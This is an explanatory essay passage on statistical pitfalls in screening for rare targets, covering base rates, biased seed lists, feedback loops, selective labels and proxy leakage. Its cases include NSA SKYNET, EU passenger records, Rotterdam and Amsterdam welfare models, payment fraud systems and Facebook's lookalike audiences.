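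Jonas and Harper recommend following links from known suspects instead of searching for patterns. The CIA already knew that two future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were connected to al-Qaeda. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. Other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card, so investigators could have moved from one to the next. Jonas and Harper admit that this is easier to see in hindsight. Still, the likelihood ratio supports their advice, because very few innocent people share an address or a credit card with a known terrorist, while many travel a lot or have recently moved.

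A committee that included a former president of MIT and Seattle's police chief reached a similar conclusion, according to Reason (2009). The committee did not object to analysing the data of particular suspects, but it concluded that automatically finding terrorists' digital tracks in the general population was not possible. Such claims are difficult to test from outside because, as Harper (2007) told the Senate, secrecy makes it hard to know which security programmes use data mining at all, let alone whether it works.

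### The reply that a flag is only a lead

Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, answered Jonas and Harper before the Senate Judiciary Committee in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He accepted their arithmetic. In his own example, a search of 300 million people that is 99.9% accurate finds 2,997 of 3,000 terrorists and wrongly flags 299,997 other people. But he argued that no sensible agency would treat everyone flagged as a terrorist, and that a flag should lead only to further checks, never to an automatic penalty.

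He proposed judging a search by its lift, the precision divided by the base rate. If there are 1,000 couriers, someone checking phones at random would have to check 55,000 on average to find one. The better SKYNET model reduces this to about ten, a lift of about 5,600. But agencies do not investigate people at random, so it is more useful to compare the model with the leads they already have. Following up a suspect's phone calls may work better than using a list that is 10% correct.

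Jonas had accepted something close to this. Taipale quotes a blog post from earlier in 2006 in which Jonas wrote that data mining can help when a government has too many subjects of interest to pursue at once, such as hundreds of thousands of people with expired visas. The two disagree less than it first appears, since both would use patterns to rank people an agency already has a reason to look at.

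Taipale also proposed a way around the shortage of examples. Terrorists have to do more ordinary things before an attack, such as obtaining false documents, moving money and buying weapons. These activities are much more common than attacks, so a model can learn to recognise them. But a model trained on identity theft finds identity thieves, most of whom have nothing to do with terrorism, and the agency still has to work out which ones do.

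His strongest argument is that an agency can screen in stages. It starts with a smaller group in which terrorists are more common than in the general population, applies a quick check, and then uses slower, more accurate checks only on those who remain. If it confirms a suspect, it investigates that person's contacts to find people the earlier stages missed. For example, it could search all frequent-flyer accounts for ones that several people share, and then look for any shared with a suspected terrorist.

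Starting with a smaller group makes a large difference. The Israeli agency's pool held 200,000 young men, and more than 100 lone attackers had appeared in 2015. If the pool contained 100 future attackers and a tool found half of them, half the men it flagged would be attackers if it made one false flag for every 4,000 men, instead of one for every 110,000 phones. Ramati calls this probably the best statistical scenario for such a tool, though he found no evidence that it worked. The gain comes from evidence the agency already used to choose the pool, so the model can't count a man's age or sex again when it scores him.

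### What a second check adds

Suppose the NSA checks all 4,900 phones that the better SKYNET model flags, using a check that finds something suspicious about 80% of couriers and 4% of other people, which is a likelihood ratio of 20. If the check is independent of the model's score, 400 of the 500 couriers would stay on the list, along with 176 of the 4,400 others, so about 69% of the people on it would be couriers. The formula gives the same result, because odds of about 1 to 9 multiplied by 20 are a little over 2 to 1.

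Now suppose the check uses the same location data as the model, and tests whether the phone has visited cities where militants operate. Among phone owners in general, perhaps only 4% of non-couriers have done so, which again gives a ratio of 20. But the model picked the 4,400 others because they travel like couriers, so perhaps 60% of them have visited those cities.

| Check on the 4,900 flagged phones | Couriers remaining | Others remaining | Precision |
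|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| Independent, such as a reliable informant | 400 | 176 | 69% |
| Based on the same location data | 400 | 2,640 | 13% |

Both checks would look equally good if the NSA tested them on the general population, but their value depends on how often they clear innocent people the model has already flagged. Even the independent check leaves 176 innocent people on the list and removes 100 couriers the model had found. It helps the model with the 0.18% false positive rate much less, raising its precision from 0.5% to about 9%.

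Taipale cites *United States v. Lopez* (1971), in which a federal court accepted a behavioural profile of hijackers as a reason to search airline passengers, although only 6% of those searched on that basis were armed. A search shows within minutes whether somebody has a gun, so officers can let the other 94% go. But finding a gun doesn't prove that a passenger planned a hijacking, since some people carrying guns had no such plan. No similar search can show what a young man with an angry Facebook page will do next month.

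The people doing the check may also rely on the score. One retired Israeli agent told Ramati that the main job was to decide which people the tool had "ranked high by mistake", and that agents approved some action against the rest. A person therefore stays on the list unless someone finds a reason to remove them, so a hurried check will catch few mistakes. Ramati also relays the account of an officer who used a target-selection system in Gaza, spent about 20 seconds on each target and described the role as "a stamp of approval". In 20 seconds a person can do little more than read the evidence the machine has already used.

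### The EU's passenger records

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send records of every passenger on flights into and out of the EU to a special unit in each country. These passenger name records include travel dates, itineraries, contact details and payment information. The unit compares them by computer with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which describe the kind of passenger the authorities are looking for. An officer must review every match by hand before the unit passes it on to the police or another authority (Thönnes, 2021).

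A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the law. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) upheld the directive, but only on a strict reading. The false matches were a serious problem for the system's defenders. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) reports that the Court noted that five out of six people flagged by the automated search were false matches.

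This means a precision of about 17%, well above SKYNET's in the example with 1,000 couriers. But a match counts as correct here if it survives an officer's review, which doesn't show that the passenger has committed or is planning a crime. A match with a database of wanted people is also easier to verify than a match with a profile, because the officer can check whether the passenger is the person listed.

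In its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the CJEU acknowledges a "fairly substantial number" of false positives in 2018 and 2019 and says that the screening system's suitability depends essentially on human review. Countries must therefore give officers clear rules and objective criteria for that review. The Court also ruled that a country can screen all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat, and must otherwise choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports.

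The Court also limited the criteria. The units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. The criteria must target people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect, must not discriminate directly or indirectly, and must take account of evidence in a person's favour. For a system looking for couriers, such evidence could include that someone reports on militants for a living. Passengers must also be able to understand how the criteria work, so they can decide whether to go to court.

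These rules do not clearly rule out lookalike modelling. An analyst could train a model on past offenders, review its weights and then fix them, so that the model no longer changed by itself. A simple logistic regression might pass. A model built on embeddings would have more trouble, because the Court was worried that nobody could explain an opaque system's decisions to the passenger or to a judge. Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula note in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the exact scope of the ban is open to debate.

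Thönnes and Vavoula are more troubled by what the Court left out. Its judgment never addresses the base rate problem, although lawyers raised it at the hearing. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officers can review thousands of false matches properly, and they warn that reviewers tend to accept the computer's suggestions most readily when the suggestions fit their own prejudices. The Court also gave no figure for how many false matches would be too many. If 300 million passengers fly in a year, a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag 30,000 innocent people.

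## Learning from the cases that were caught

A shop can build its seed list from its customers, but a seed list of fraudsters or militants includes only those whom investigators caught. The list therefore depends on where investigators looked as well as on who broke the rules. This violates the random-draw assumption, under which every member of the group has the same chance of being on the list.

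### Two districts with equal fraud

Suppose districts A and B each have 50,000 welfare recipients, and 2% of the recipients in each are committing fraud. Of the agency's first 100 checks, 80 are in district A, perhaps because its office is there. On average, those checks uncover 1.6 frauds in A and 0.4 in B, so 80% of the expected seeds come from A. The table shows the expected result if the agency keeps the same split for 10,000 checks and picks people at random within each district.

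| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Fraudsters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People checked | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds found (the seed list) | 160 | 40 |
| Seeds as a share of recipients | 0.32% | 0.08% |
| Frauds found per check | 2% | 2% |

A classifier that separates seeds from everyone else estimates the chance that a person is on the list. That chance is four times as high in A, so the model rates A's residents four times as suspect as B's. Neither more checks with the same split nor the usual correction, which divides every output by the same number, would change this. The agency has caught 16% of the fraudsters in A but 4% of those in B, so A's outputs must be divided by 0.16 and B's by 0.04 to give the correct 2% for both.

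A simpler solution is for the agency to also keep records of the checks that found nothing. It can then see that it finds fraud equally often in both districts, as the last row of the table shows. This works only because it picked people at random within each district. If it had checked people in A after tip-offs, it might have found fraud in 10% of those checks, and A would again look worse than B.

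### When the scores decide where to look

The error becomes harder to undo once the agency uses the scores to choose its next checks. If it checked only the highest-scoring people, it would stop looking in B, and every new seed would come from A.

Lum and Isaac demonstrated such a feedback loop in 2016 with PredPol, a program that Los Angeles police used for planning patrols. They simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared its choices with an estimate, based on public health data, of where drug users lived. As the simulated police recorded the crimes they found, the program kept sending them back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the true crime rates.

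Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. An agency that started with the 160 and 40 seeds from the example would send roughly 80% of its checks to A forever, very probably between 74% and 86%, and would never discover that the crime rates are the same.

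A small real difference makes the outcome more extreme. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of its visits to A and 11% of its visits to B. If half of the balls are red, the chance that the next new ball is red is

(0.5 × 10%) / (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 11%) = 47.6%

This is below the current share of 50%, so the share of red tends to fall. At a share of 40%, the chance is 37.7%, again lower than the share. The decline continues to zero, and in the long run all patrols go to B.

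Crimes that residents report are different, because they enter the records regardless of where the police patrol. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run share of patrols when the records mix both kinds of crime. The table applies the formula to the same two areas, assuming that residents report crime at the true rates. A fair split would send 47.6% of patrols to A.

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Long-run share of patrols sent to A |
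|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 47.6% |

Reports never quite remove the feedback loop unless they are the only data, but here giving them half the weight corrects most of the error it causes. This assumes that people in A report as large a share of crimes as people elsewhere. If they reported a smaller share, the police would have a new error that more reports could not correct.

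### Payments with no outcome

When a cardholder notices a payment they didn't make, they dispute it, and the bank takes the money back from the merchant. Payment companies learn from these reversals, known as chargebacks, which of the payments they allowed were fraudulent, without anyone having to investigate.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT-Seq*, measured how long chargebacks take to arrive at Ant International, a payments company. Of the chargebacks recorded for payments made in April and May 2026, 64% had arrived within 30 days and 94% within 90. Until a chargeback arrives, a fraudulent payment can look honest because nobody has reported it yet. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes 20 suspicious accounts that were missing from a list of known fraudsters. A test against that list would have counted all 20 as false positives, but the platform later deactivated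 every one of them, and its case notes indicated payment fraud.

Waiting for chargebacks won't show whether the payments that the company blocked were fraudulent, because a blocked payment can't produce a chargeback. This is the selective labels problem, in which the company's own decisions determine which outcomes it can see.

In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much data this can affect. They work at eBay and had 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes from one month and 3.91 million blocked payments with no known outcomes. They trained a system on both, using eBay's newest fraud score in place of the missing outcomes.

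Precision by value is the share of the money in flagged payments that was fraudulent. At the threshold where the system caught 80% of fraud by value, its precision by value was 55%. A version trained only on approved payments reached 50%, and eBay's existing model reached 47%. Results varied at higher recall, and at 90% the version trained only on approved payments was better in three of the four months tested.

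Measuring precision requires known outcomes, so this test could cover only payments that eBay had approved. It shows that the blocked payments were useful for training, but not that the system judged them correctly. Qu and colleagues warn that if the old system blocked payments because of something the new score doesn't take into account, training could pass on the old system's bias.

Han and colleagues avoided the problem by not blocking anything at first. Between June and October 2026, Ant International randomly assigned about 28 million payments to three models: the decision-tree system it already used, a newer neural network, and TRIDENT-Seq, which learns from unlabelled payment histories before it sees any confirmed fraud. For eight weeks, the models scored payments in the company's small-merchant business without blocking any. The researchers then waited for the chargebacks and counted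 how much of the fraud was among the highest-scoring 0.5% of payments.

Measured recall was 7% for the old system, 17% for the neural network and 30% for TRIDENT-Seq. These are real measurements, which companies that block suspicious payments can't normally get. In the following ten weeks, each model acted on the 0.5% of payments it scored highest. Among small merchants, the chargeback rate was 28% lower under TRIDENT-Seq than under the old system (95% confidence interval 11% to 42%).

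The last payments had only 11 days to produce chargebacks, but this affected all three models equally. The 0.5% limit also stopped any model from winning by acting on more payments. But the chargeback rate doesn't show how many honest customers each model inconvenienced.

TRIDENT-Seq also did well with few seeds. In a digital wallet business, it found more fraud after training on 76 confirmed frauds than the same network without the earlier stage did after training on all 732.

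### Offenders who change their behaviour

Fraudsters react to being blocked, and this changes the seed list. Han and colleagues describe a user, apparently a fraudster, who tried a new card after a rejection, then changed both card and device after a second rejection. That attempt succeeded, two minutes after the first one. Only the successful attempt could produce a chargeback, so a model trained on chargebacks would learn what this fraud looked like after the user had changed tactics to get past the old system.

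A new kind of fraud can also be over before its first labels arrive. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, replayed nine weeks of payments at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. In week eight, a coordinated attack produced 206 small frauds. A periodically retrained model caught only 9 percentage points more of them than a model trained once, before the test began. By comparing each payment with the customer's own recent ones, a language model that had seen no examples of the attack caught 38 points more than the model trained once.

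However, the language model caught 16 percentage points fewer of the 55 high-value frauds than the model trained once. It overtook that model on these frauds only after the researchers added rules drawn from its past mistakes and checked against confirmed outcomes. This is one small test on about 16,000 payments, but it suggests that resemblance to past fraud and departure from a customer's own habits help catch different frauds.

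In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes a fraud model at the payments company Stripe that was trained on one year's data and worked well. A year later, a model with the same features and method did much worse. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour to some extent, but Manapat says the main cause was that the first model had blocked the fraud that was easiest to recognise, so the second had few examples of it to learn from.

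### Rotterdam's risk model

Welfare offices have no equivalent of a chargeback, so they learn who broke the rules mainly by investigating people. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists working with the magazine WIRED, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries to learn about such systems. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over the model itself, and it also accidentally disclosed the training data in a file of charts.

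*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that the system combined 500 small decision trees and used 315 features, ranging from age and address to caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Some only had to show documents, while others had investigators search their homes.

Rotterdam did keep the records of investigations that found nothing. Its training data covered 12,707 past investigations, according to the WIRED article republished by PS News (2023), and the model learned to separate the people who had broken the rules from those who hadn't. But the city had picked some of these people at random, some because of tip-offs, and some in campaigns against particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The model's selections also went into the training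 data for later versions.

About half of the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with about 21% in the random sample. Braun and colleagues point out that differences between the selection methods can create false patterns. If tip-offs uncover more fraud than campaigns do, and most tip-offs are about women, the model will associate women with fraud even if men commit just as much.

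The data also contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Yet age was the model's most important feature, and younger people got higher scores. If the city had investigated young people mainly when it already suspected them, those 52 would not be representative of other young people.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a breach 21% of the time, checks on people the model flagged would find one about 32% of the time, and about two out of three of those people would have done nothing wrong. By comparison, the shop's closest 1% of users were six times as likely to buy as the average user.

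The journalists did not have the outcomes of the investigations, so they couldn't tell whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. No one has shown that a feedback loop developed, though the conditions for one were present. Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after tests found bias that the city could not remove. The entry *Reexamining benefit recipients* in the Dutch government's algorithm register lists the system as out of use from February 2022.

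### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took much more care with its system, Smart Check, and still abandoned it. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applications while rejecting a larger share of those it investigated. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) presents the result as a failure.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 features and a method that shows how much each one contributes to a score. The model sent any application with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. Amsterdam had trained it on past investigations, in which caseworkers had labelled more than half of the applications as worth investigating. The city admitted that these labels were partly subjective.

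Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Specialists re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then gave more weight to training examples of Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who hadn't. In a new test, the difference almost disappeared.

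From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all new applications. The bias reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others. Investigations increased, and investigators found problems about as often as they had under the old process. The city announced in November that it would shelve the project.

Investigations probably rose because more than half of the people in the training data were labelled as flagged, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Assuming for simplicity that the share in the training data was exactly half, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. Because the two groups were the same size, 1.27 is also the likelihood ratio of the person's features. If 7% of real applications deserve investigation, the odds for this person are 1.27 × 7 / 93, a probability of about 9%. To flag only people whose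 real chance was above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

Lighthouse Reports agrees that a higher threshold would have dealt with the excess flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. The weights had balanced the errors on one set of applications, but might not do so on another.

### What better data costs

Random checks are the most direct remedy, because they give everyone the same chance of being on the list of known cases. Rotterdam's random sample is the only reason anyone knows that about 21% of its recipients had broken a rule. The rarer the status, the more checks are needed. Finding 20 members is enough to estimate the base rate to within about 40%, and this table shows how many random checks that takes on average.

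| Status | Base rate | Checks needed | Non-members checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of welfare rules, Rotterdam | 21% | 95 | 75 |
| Welfare fraud, the two districts | 2% | 1,000 | 980 |
| Courier, if there are 1,000 among 55 million phones | 0.0018% | 1,100,000 | 1,099,980 |

Random checks would take Rotterdam little effort, but they are hopeless for the NSA. The 75 people in Rotterdam would have to answer questions about their bank statements, and perhaps have their homes searched, without having given anyone a reason for suspicion. People wrongly flagged by a model go through the same thing, however, and random checks at least spread the burden evenly.

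An agency can also mix random selection with the scores. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study insurers, which usually investigate only the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. In their simulations, an insurer that does this may never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it investigates. They propose choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of being chosen proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. In the simulations, the model then learned the true pattern.

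Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims and can investigate 100 of them. The model gives 500 claims a 10% chance of fraud and the rest 1%. If the model is right, investigating only the high-scoring claims finds ten frauds on average. The proportional method would take about 34 claims from the high-scoring group and 66 from the rest, and find about four. The insurer gives up six frauds now to find out whether the model is wrong about the other 9,500 claims. That is a large loss, so an insurer might reasonably use the proportional method for only some of its investigations.

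Payment companies can run a similar experiment by letting a few suspicious payments through. In Manapat's example, Stripe processes a million payments and would normally block the 100,000 with scores above 50. It lets through a random 5% of those, or 5,000 payments, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that would normally be blocked, so the model would have blocked about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through, so the model's recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%. The experiment lets through 4,000 frauds that would normally be blocked, and merchants normally bear the loss.

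Manapat suggests letting through more payments with scores just above 50, where the model is least certain, and very few with scores near 100. A company could set a monthly budget for the fraud this allows, but a smaller budget makes the estimates less reliable. If the company lets through one in 1,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one counts as 1,000 payments in the estimate, so a single legitimate payment among those let through can change the result considerably.

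Tan and colleagues estimate how many honest payments the system wrongly blocks by looking at payments that scored just below the blocking threshold and went through. This method lets no additional fraud through, but it assumes that payments on either side of the threshold are alike.

Reweighting counts each known case as one divided by its chance of being checked, and it requires no additional checks. In the two districts, each seed from A would count as 1 / 0.16, or 6.25 people, and each seed from B as 1 / 0.04, or 25. Both districts would then have an estimated 1,000 fraudsters, which is correct. The same adjustment breaks the feedback loop in the urn, because a crime found in an area the police rarely visit counts for more.

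The method fails if the agency never checks some kinds of people, because there are no cases to weight. The agency must also know each person's chance of being checked, which is easy if a computer drew the names and almost impossible if caseworkers followed hunches and tip-offs. Amsterdam instead chose its weights to balance the model's results between two groups of applicants, and they did not reflect how likely each person was to be investigated.

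Security agencies have the fewest options. To copy Stripe, an agency would have to leave a random share of its suspects alone and see what they did. It could instead investigate random people with low scores, but couriers are so rare that it would almost never find one.

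## Proxies and leakage

Random checks and reweighting can correct a seed list that depends on whom investigators caught, but the model may still receive information its designers thought they had left out. Leakage is information entering or leaving a model by a route its designers did not intend. Researchers use the word for three faults.

| Fault | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute leakage | The model reconstructs a withheld attribute, such as gender, from features that correlate with it | Use seed lists with a known make-up and check whether the people selected have the same make-up |
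| Label leakage | The features contain traces of how somebody chose or labelled the cases | Use cases that somebody confirmed in a way unconnected with the features |
| Disclosure | A list or score reveals something about the people on it, or about the seeds | Compare what an outsider could work out with the list and without it |

### Why removing one feature does little

A withheld attribute gets into a model through proxies, and no single proxy has to be strong. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men have a certain habit. A guess at someone's gender based on that habit alone would be right 60% of the time. With 25 such habits, guessing the gender that most of them suggest would be right about 85% of the time, and with 101 habits about 98%. This assumes the habits are independent among women and among men. Real habits are often correlated, so it would take more of them to reach the same accuracy,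 but an advertising platform may record thousands.

Training pushes a lookalike model to reconstruct gender only if gender helps separate the seeds from everyone else. If every seed is a woman, almost any habit more common among women will raise a person's score, even though the model's data doesn't include gender.

### Facebook's audiences without gender

A lawsuit gave researchers an unusual chance to measure this. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents hide housing ads from protected groups. Facebook settled in March 2019. For ads about housing, jobs and credit, it replaced Lookalike Audiences with Special Ad Audiences, a tool that worked in the same way but ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests and ZIP code.

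Facebook kept the old tool for other ads, so Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues could compare the two in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”* (2019). They made seven seed lists of 10,000 people from New York's public voter records, ranging from no men to all men. From each list they built one audience with each tool, both containing the closest 1% of US users, or 2.3 million people. They showed both audiences the same neutral ad for Google's search engine, because Facebook automatically detected job, housing and credit ads and wouldn't run them with the old tool. Facebook reported the age and gender of the people who saw the ad.

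When all the seeds were women, 96.1% of the people who saw the lookalike ad were women, compared with 91.2% for the Special Ad Audience. (Another passage of the paper puts the first figure at over 97%.) When all the seeds were men, over 99% of the lookalike viewers and over 95% of the Special Ad Audience viewers were men. If the Special Ad Audience tool had used no information related to gender, its audiences would have had about the same mix of men and women whatever the seeds. Facebook's delivery worked against the skew towards women, since a lookalike audience built from half-male seeds produced about 70% male viewers.

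Age leaked too. The researchers made six more seed lists, each from a single age group, and both tools found people of similar ages. The largest difference was for seeds aged 65 and over, where the Special Ad Audience was up to six years younger on average.

Facebook didn't report the race of people in an audience, so the researchers worked it out by subtraction. They used voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race, to make a seed list of 10,000 white voters and a separate reference list of 900,000 white voters. They did the same for Black voters. Facebook estimates how many people an ad could reach in a day and lets advertisers exclude a list. In the researchers' example, a lookalike audience could reach 397,000 people a day, and excluding the white reference list cut this to 360,000, so about 37,000 people were in both. The reference list alone could reach 81,000,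 so the audience contained about 46% of it.

| Seeds | Tool | Share of Black reference list in the audience | Share of white reference list in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

A Black voter was 3.8 times as likely as a white voter to be in the lookalike audience built from Black seeds, and 5.1 times as likely to be in the Special Ad Audience. By this measure, removing the sensitive features made the racial skew slightly worse. Seeds drawn from registered Democrats or Republicans also produced audiences that leaned towards the same party. These results only suggest how the audiences as a whole were skewed, because most of the 2.3 million people in each were not on the North Carolina lists.

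The researchers also acted as an employer looking for people like its current staff. They generated 12 million possible Facebook staff addresses, covering every combination of two to five letters before "@fb.com", and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. Of the people shown a job ad through the resulting Special Ad Audience, 88% were men, compared with 54% when the seeds were random Americans. Facebook's own workforce was 63% male. This is one experiment with one unusual employer, but an employer who trusted the tool to avoid bias would have been misled.

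Sapiezynski and colleagues thought Facebook had done what it promised in the settlement, but that the promise was inadequate. They suggested removing both kinds of audience for housing, job and credit ads, and switching off the system that decides who within an audience sees an ad. That system could introduce its own skew. Given the same audience, it showed an ad for supermarket jobs mostly to middle-aged women and one for artificial intelligence jobs mostly to younger men.

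### The audits of 2020 and 2021

Zang's *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* used the same subtraction method in January 2020 and again a year later. Brookings' *Solving the problem of racially discriminatory advertising on Facebook* gives the main results as shares. A share of 50% means that an audience overlapped equally with same-sized lists of Black and white voters. The 2019 column gives shares calculated the same way from the overlaps above.

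| Seeds | Tool | Late 2019 | January 2020 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 79% Black | 83% Black | 89% Black |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 84% Black | 83% Black | 76% Black |
| White voters | Lookalike | 71% white | 73% white | 71% white |
| White voters | Special Ad | 77% white | 83% white | 81% white |

The two research teams got similar results, and the Special Ad Audience was at least as skewed as the lookalike in five of the six comparisons.

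Zang then chose Black seeds who had common Black names and lived in mostly Black ZIP codes. In 2020 this raised the Black share of the Special Ad Audience from 83% to 97%. The tool ignored ZIP codes, so it must have relied on other traits these seeds shared. Brookings suggests that racial groups tend to behave differently online and that Americans often have friends mostly of their own race. A landlord could therefore have discriminated deliberately by choosing which customers to upload.

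### What changed after the 2022 settlement

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and settled the case within days. According to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing. Cormican (2022), in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, announced that Meta had chosen to end them for job and credit ads too. From 12 October, Meta paused any remaining campaigns that used them.

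The settlement also covered delivery, the stage at which Meta's system picks who within the chosen audience sees an ad. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes a shift in public concern from advertisers' targeting to this stage. Meta had to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it:

variance = ½ × (|*E*₁ − *D*₁| + |*E*₂ − *D*₂| + …)

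*E* is a group's share of all the ads recently shown to people who fit the advertiser's targeting, and *D* is its share of the views of this ad. If *E* is 50% for both men and women, but *D* is 40% for men and 60% for women, the variance is 10%. The Justice Department required Meta, by the end of 2023, to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race.

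To reduce the variance, Meta changes how much an ad bids to appear in front of particular users. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the part of the system that decides whether to raise or lower the bid receives an embedding of the user and the latest variance, but not anyone's gender or race. It can correct a skew only because the embedding contains traces of gender and race, so it relies on the same leakage that defeated the 2019 settlement. Meta still needs to know the overall gender and racial mix to measure the variance, so it uses the gender people state and estimates race from surname and ZIP code.

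The outside reviewer Guidehouse confirmed that Meta met its targets from May to August 2024, but Guidehouse worked from totals Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical campaigns, one with the system and one without. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. Splitting the budget between groups reached more people from every group and cost less than Meta's method.

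They also criticise the target because it counts views rather than people, so showing an ad ten times to one woman counts the same as showing it once to each of ten women. Meta could also meet the target by showing an ad to fewer men without showing it to any more women, which would not help anyone find a flat.

Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated that May, bars lookalike audiences for ads about housing, jobs and financial products. In the United States, advertisers can't choose an age range or gender for these ads, or target an area with a radius under 15 miles. The "financial products" category replaced the narrower "credit" category in January 2025.

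College ads can raise the same problem. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, is suing Meta, alleging that it steers for-profit college ads towards Black users and public college ads towards white users. Brookings cites research by Princeton academics that found this pattern even with neutral targeting. On 24 July 2025 a court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss the case, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*.

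### Answers hidden in the labels

Label leakage makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a bank trains a fraud model on last year's accounts, and one feature is the number of calls the customer made to the fraud department. Customers call after they discover a fraud, so the feature separates fraudulent accounts from honest ones almost perfectly in the old data. But when a new payment arrives, nobody has called about it yet, so the feature is useless. The bank can catch this by checking whether it would have known each feature's value when it had to decide.

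The fault is harder to notice when it comes from how the examples were chosen. The NSA's analysts kept SKYNET's extra seeds because their travel patterns were "interesting", and the model's features also described how phones travelled. On this reading of the slides, travel patterns helped decide both which phones were examples of couriers and which phones the model picked out.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that couriers travel no more than anyone else and 5% of all phones have interesting travel patterns. Analysts collect 1,000 numbers from reports and keep the 50 with such patterns as seeds. They train a model on 40 of these and hold out the other ten to test it. The model flags every phone with such patterns, so it flags all ten held-out seeds and only 5% of random phones. The test gives a likelihood ratio of 20 for a trait whose real ratio is 1.

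SKYNET's case was probably much less severe. The seven original couriers travelled more than typical phone owners, but the slides give no sign that anyone chose them with the travel filter. The slides also don't make clear which phones the analysts hid when they tested the model with extra seeds. If they hid only the original seven, as in their earlier test, the lower false positive rate reported for that model is not circular. If they also hid some of the extra seeds, part of the improvement came from the model relearning the analysts' own filter.

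The analysts' other evidence was that the NSA was already targeting six of the model's top 100 phones, 46 times the 0.13 expected by chance. If that chance rate held across all 55 million phones, the NSA was targeting about 70,000 of them, far too many for most to belong to couriers.

The NSA may have become interested in some of the phones' owners because of their travel, or because they appeared in the same reports that supplied the extra seeds. The model's results would then match the NSA's choices because both relied on the same information. When the analysts added the extra seeds, the number of targeted phones in the top 500 rose from five to 21, but shared information would explain that rise as well as a better model would.

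It seems unlikely that the explanation is simply that the analysts left the seeds in the ranking, where a model would naturally put them near the top. When the seven known couriers were the only seeds, just one targeted phone reached the top 100. There should have been about seven if the couriers' phones were still in the ranking and the NSA was targeting them.

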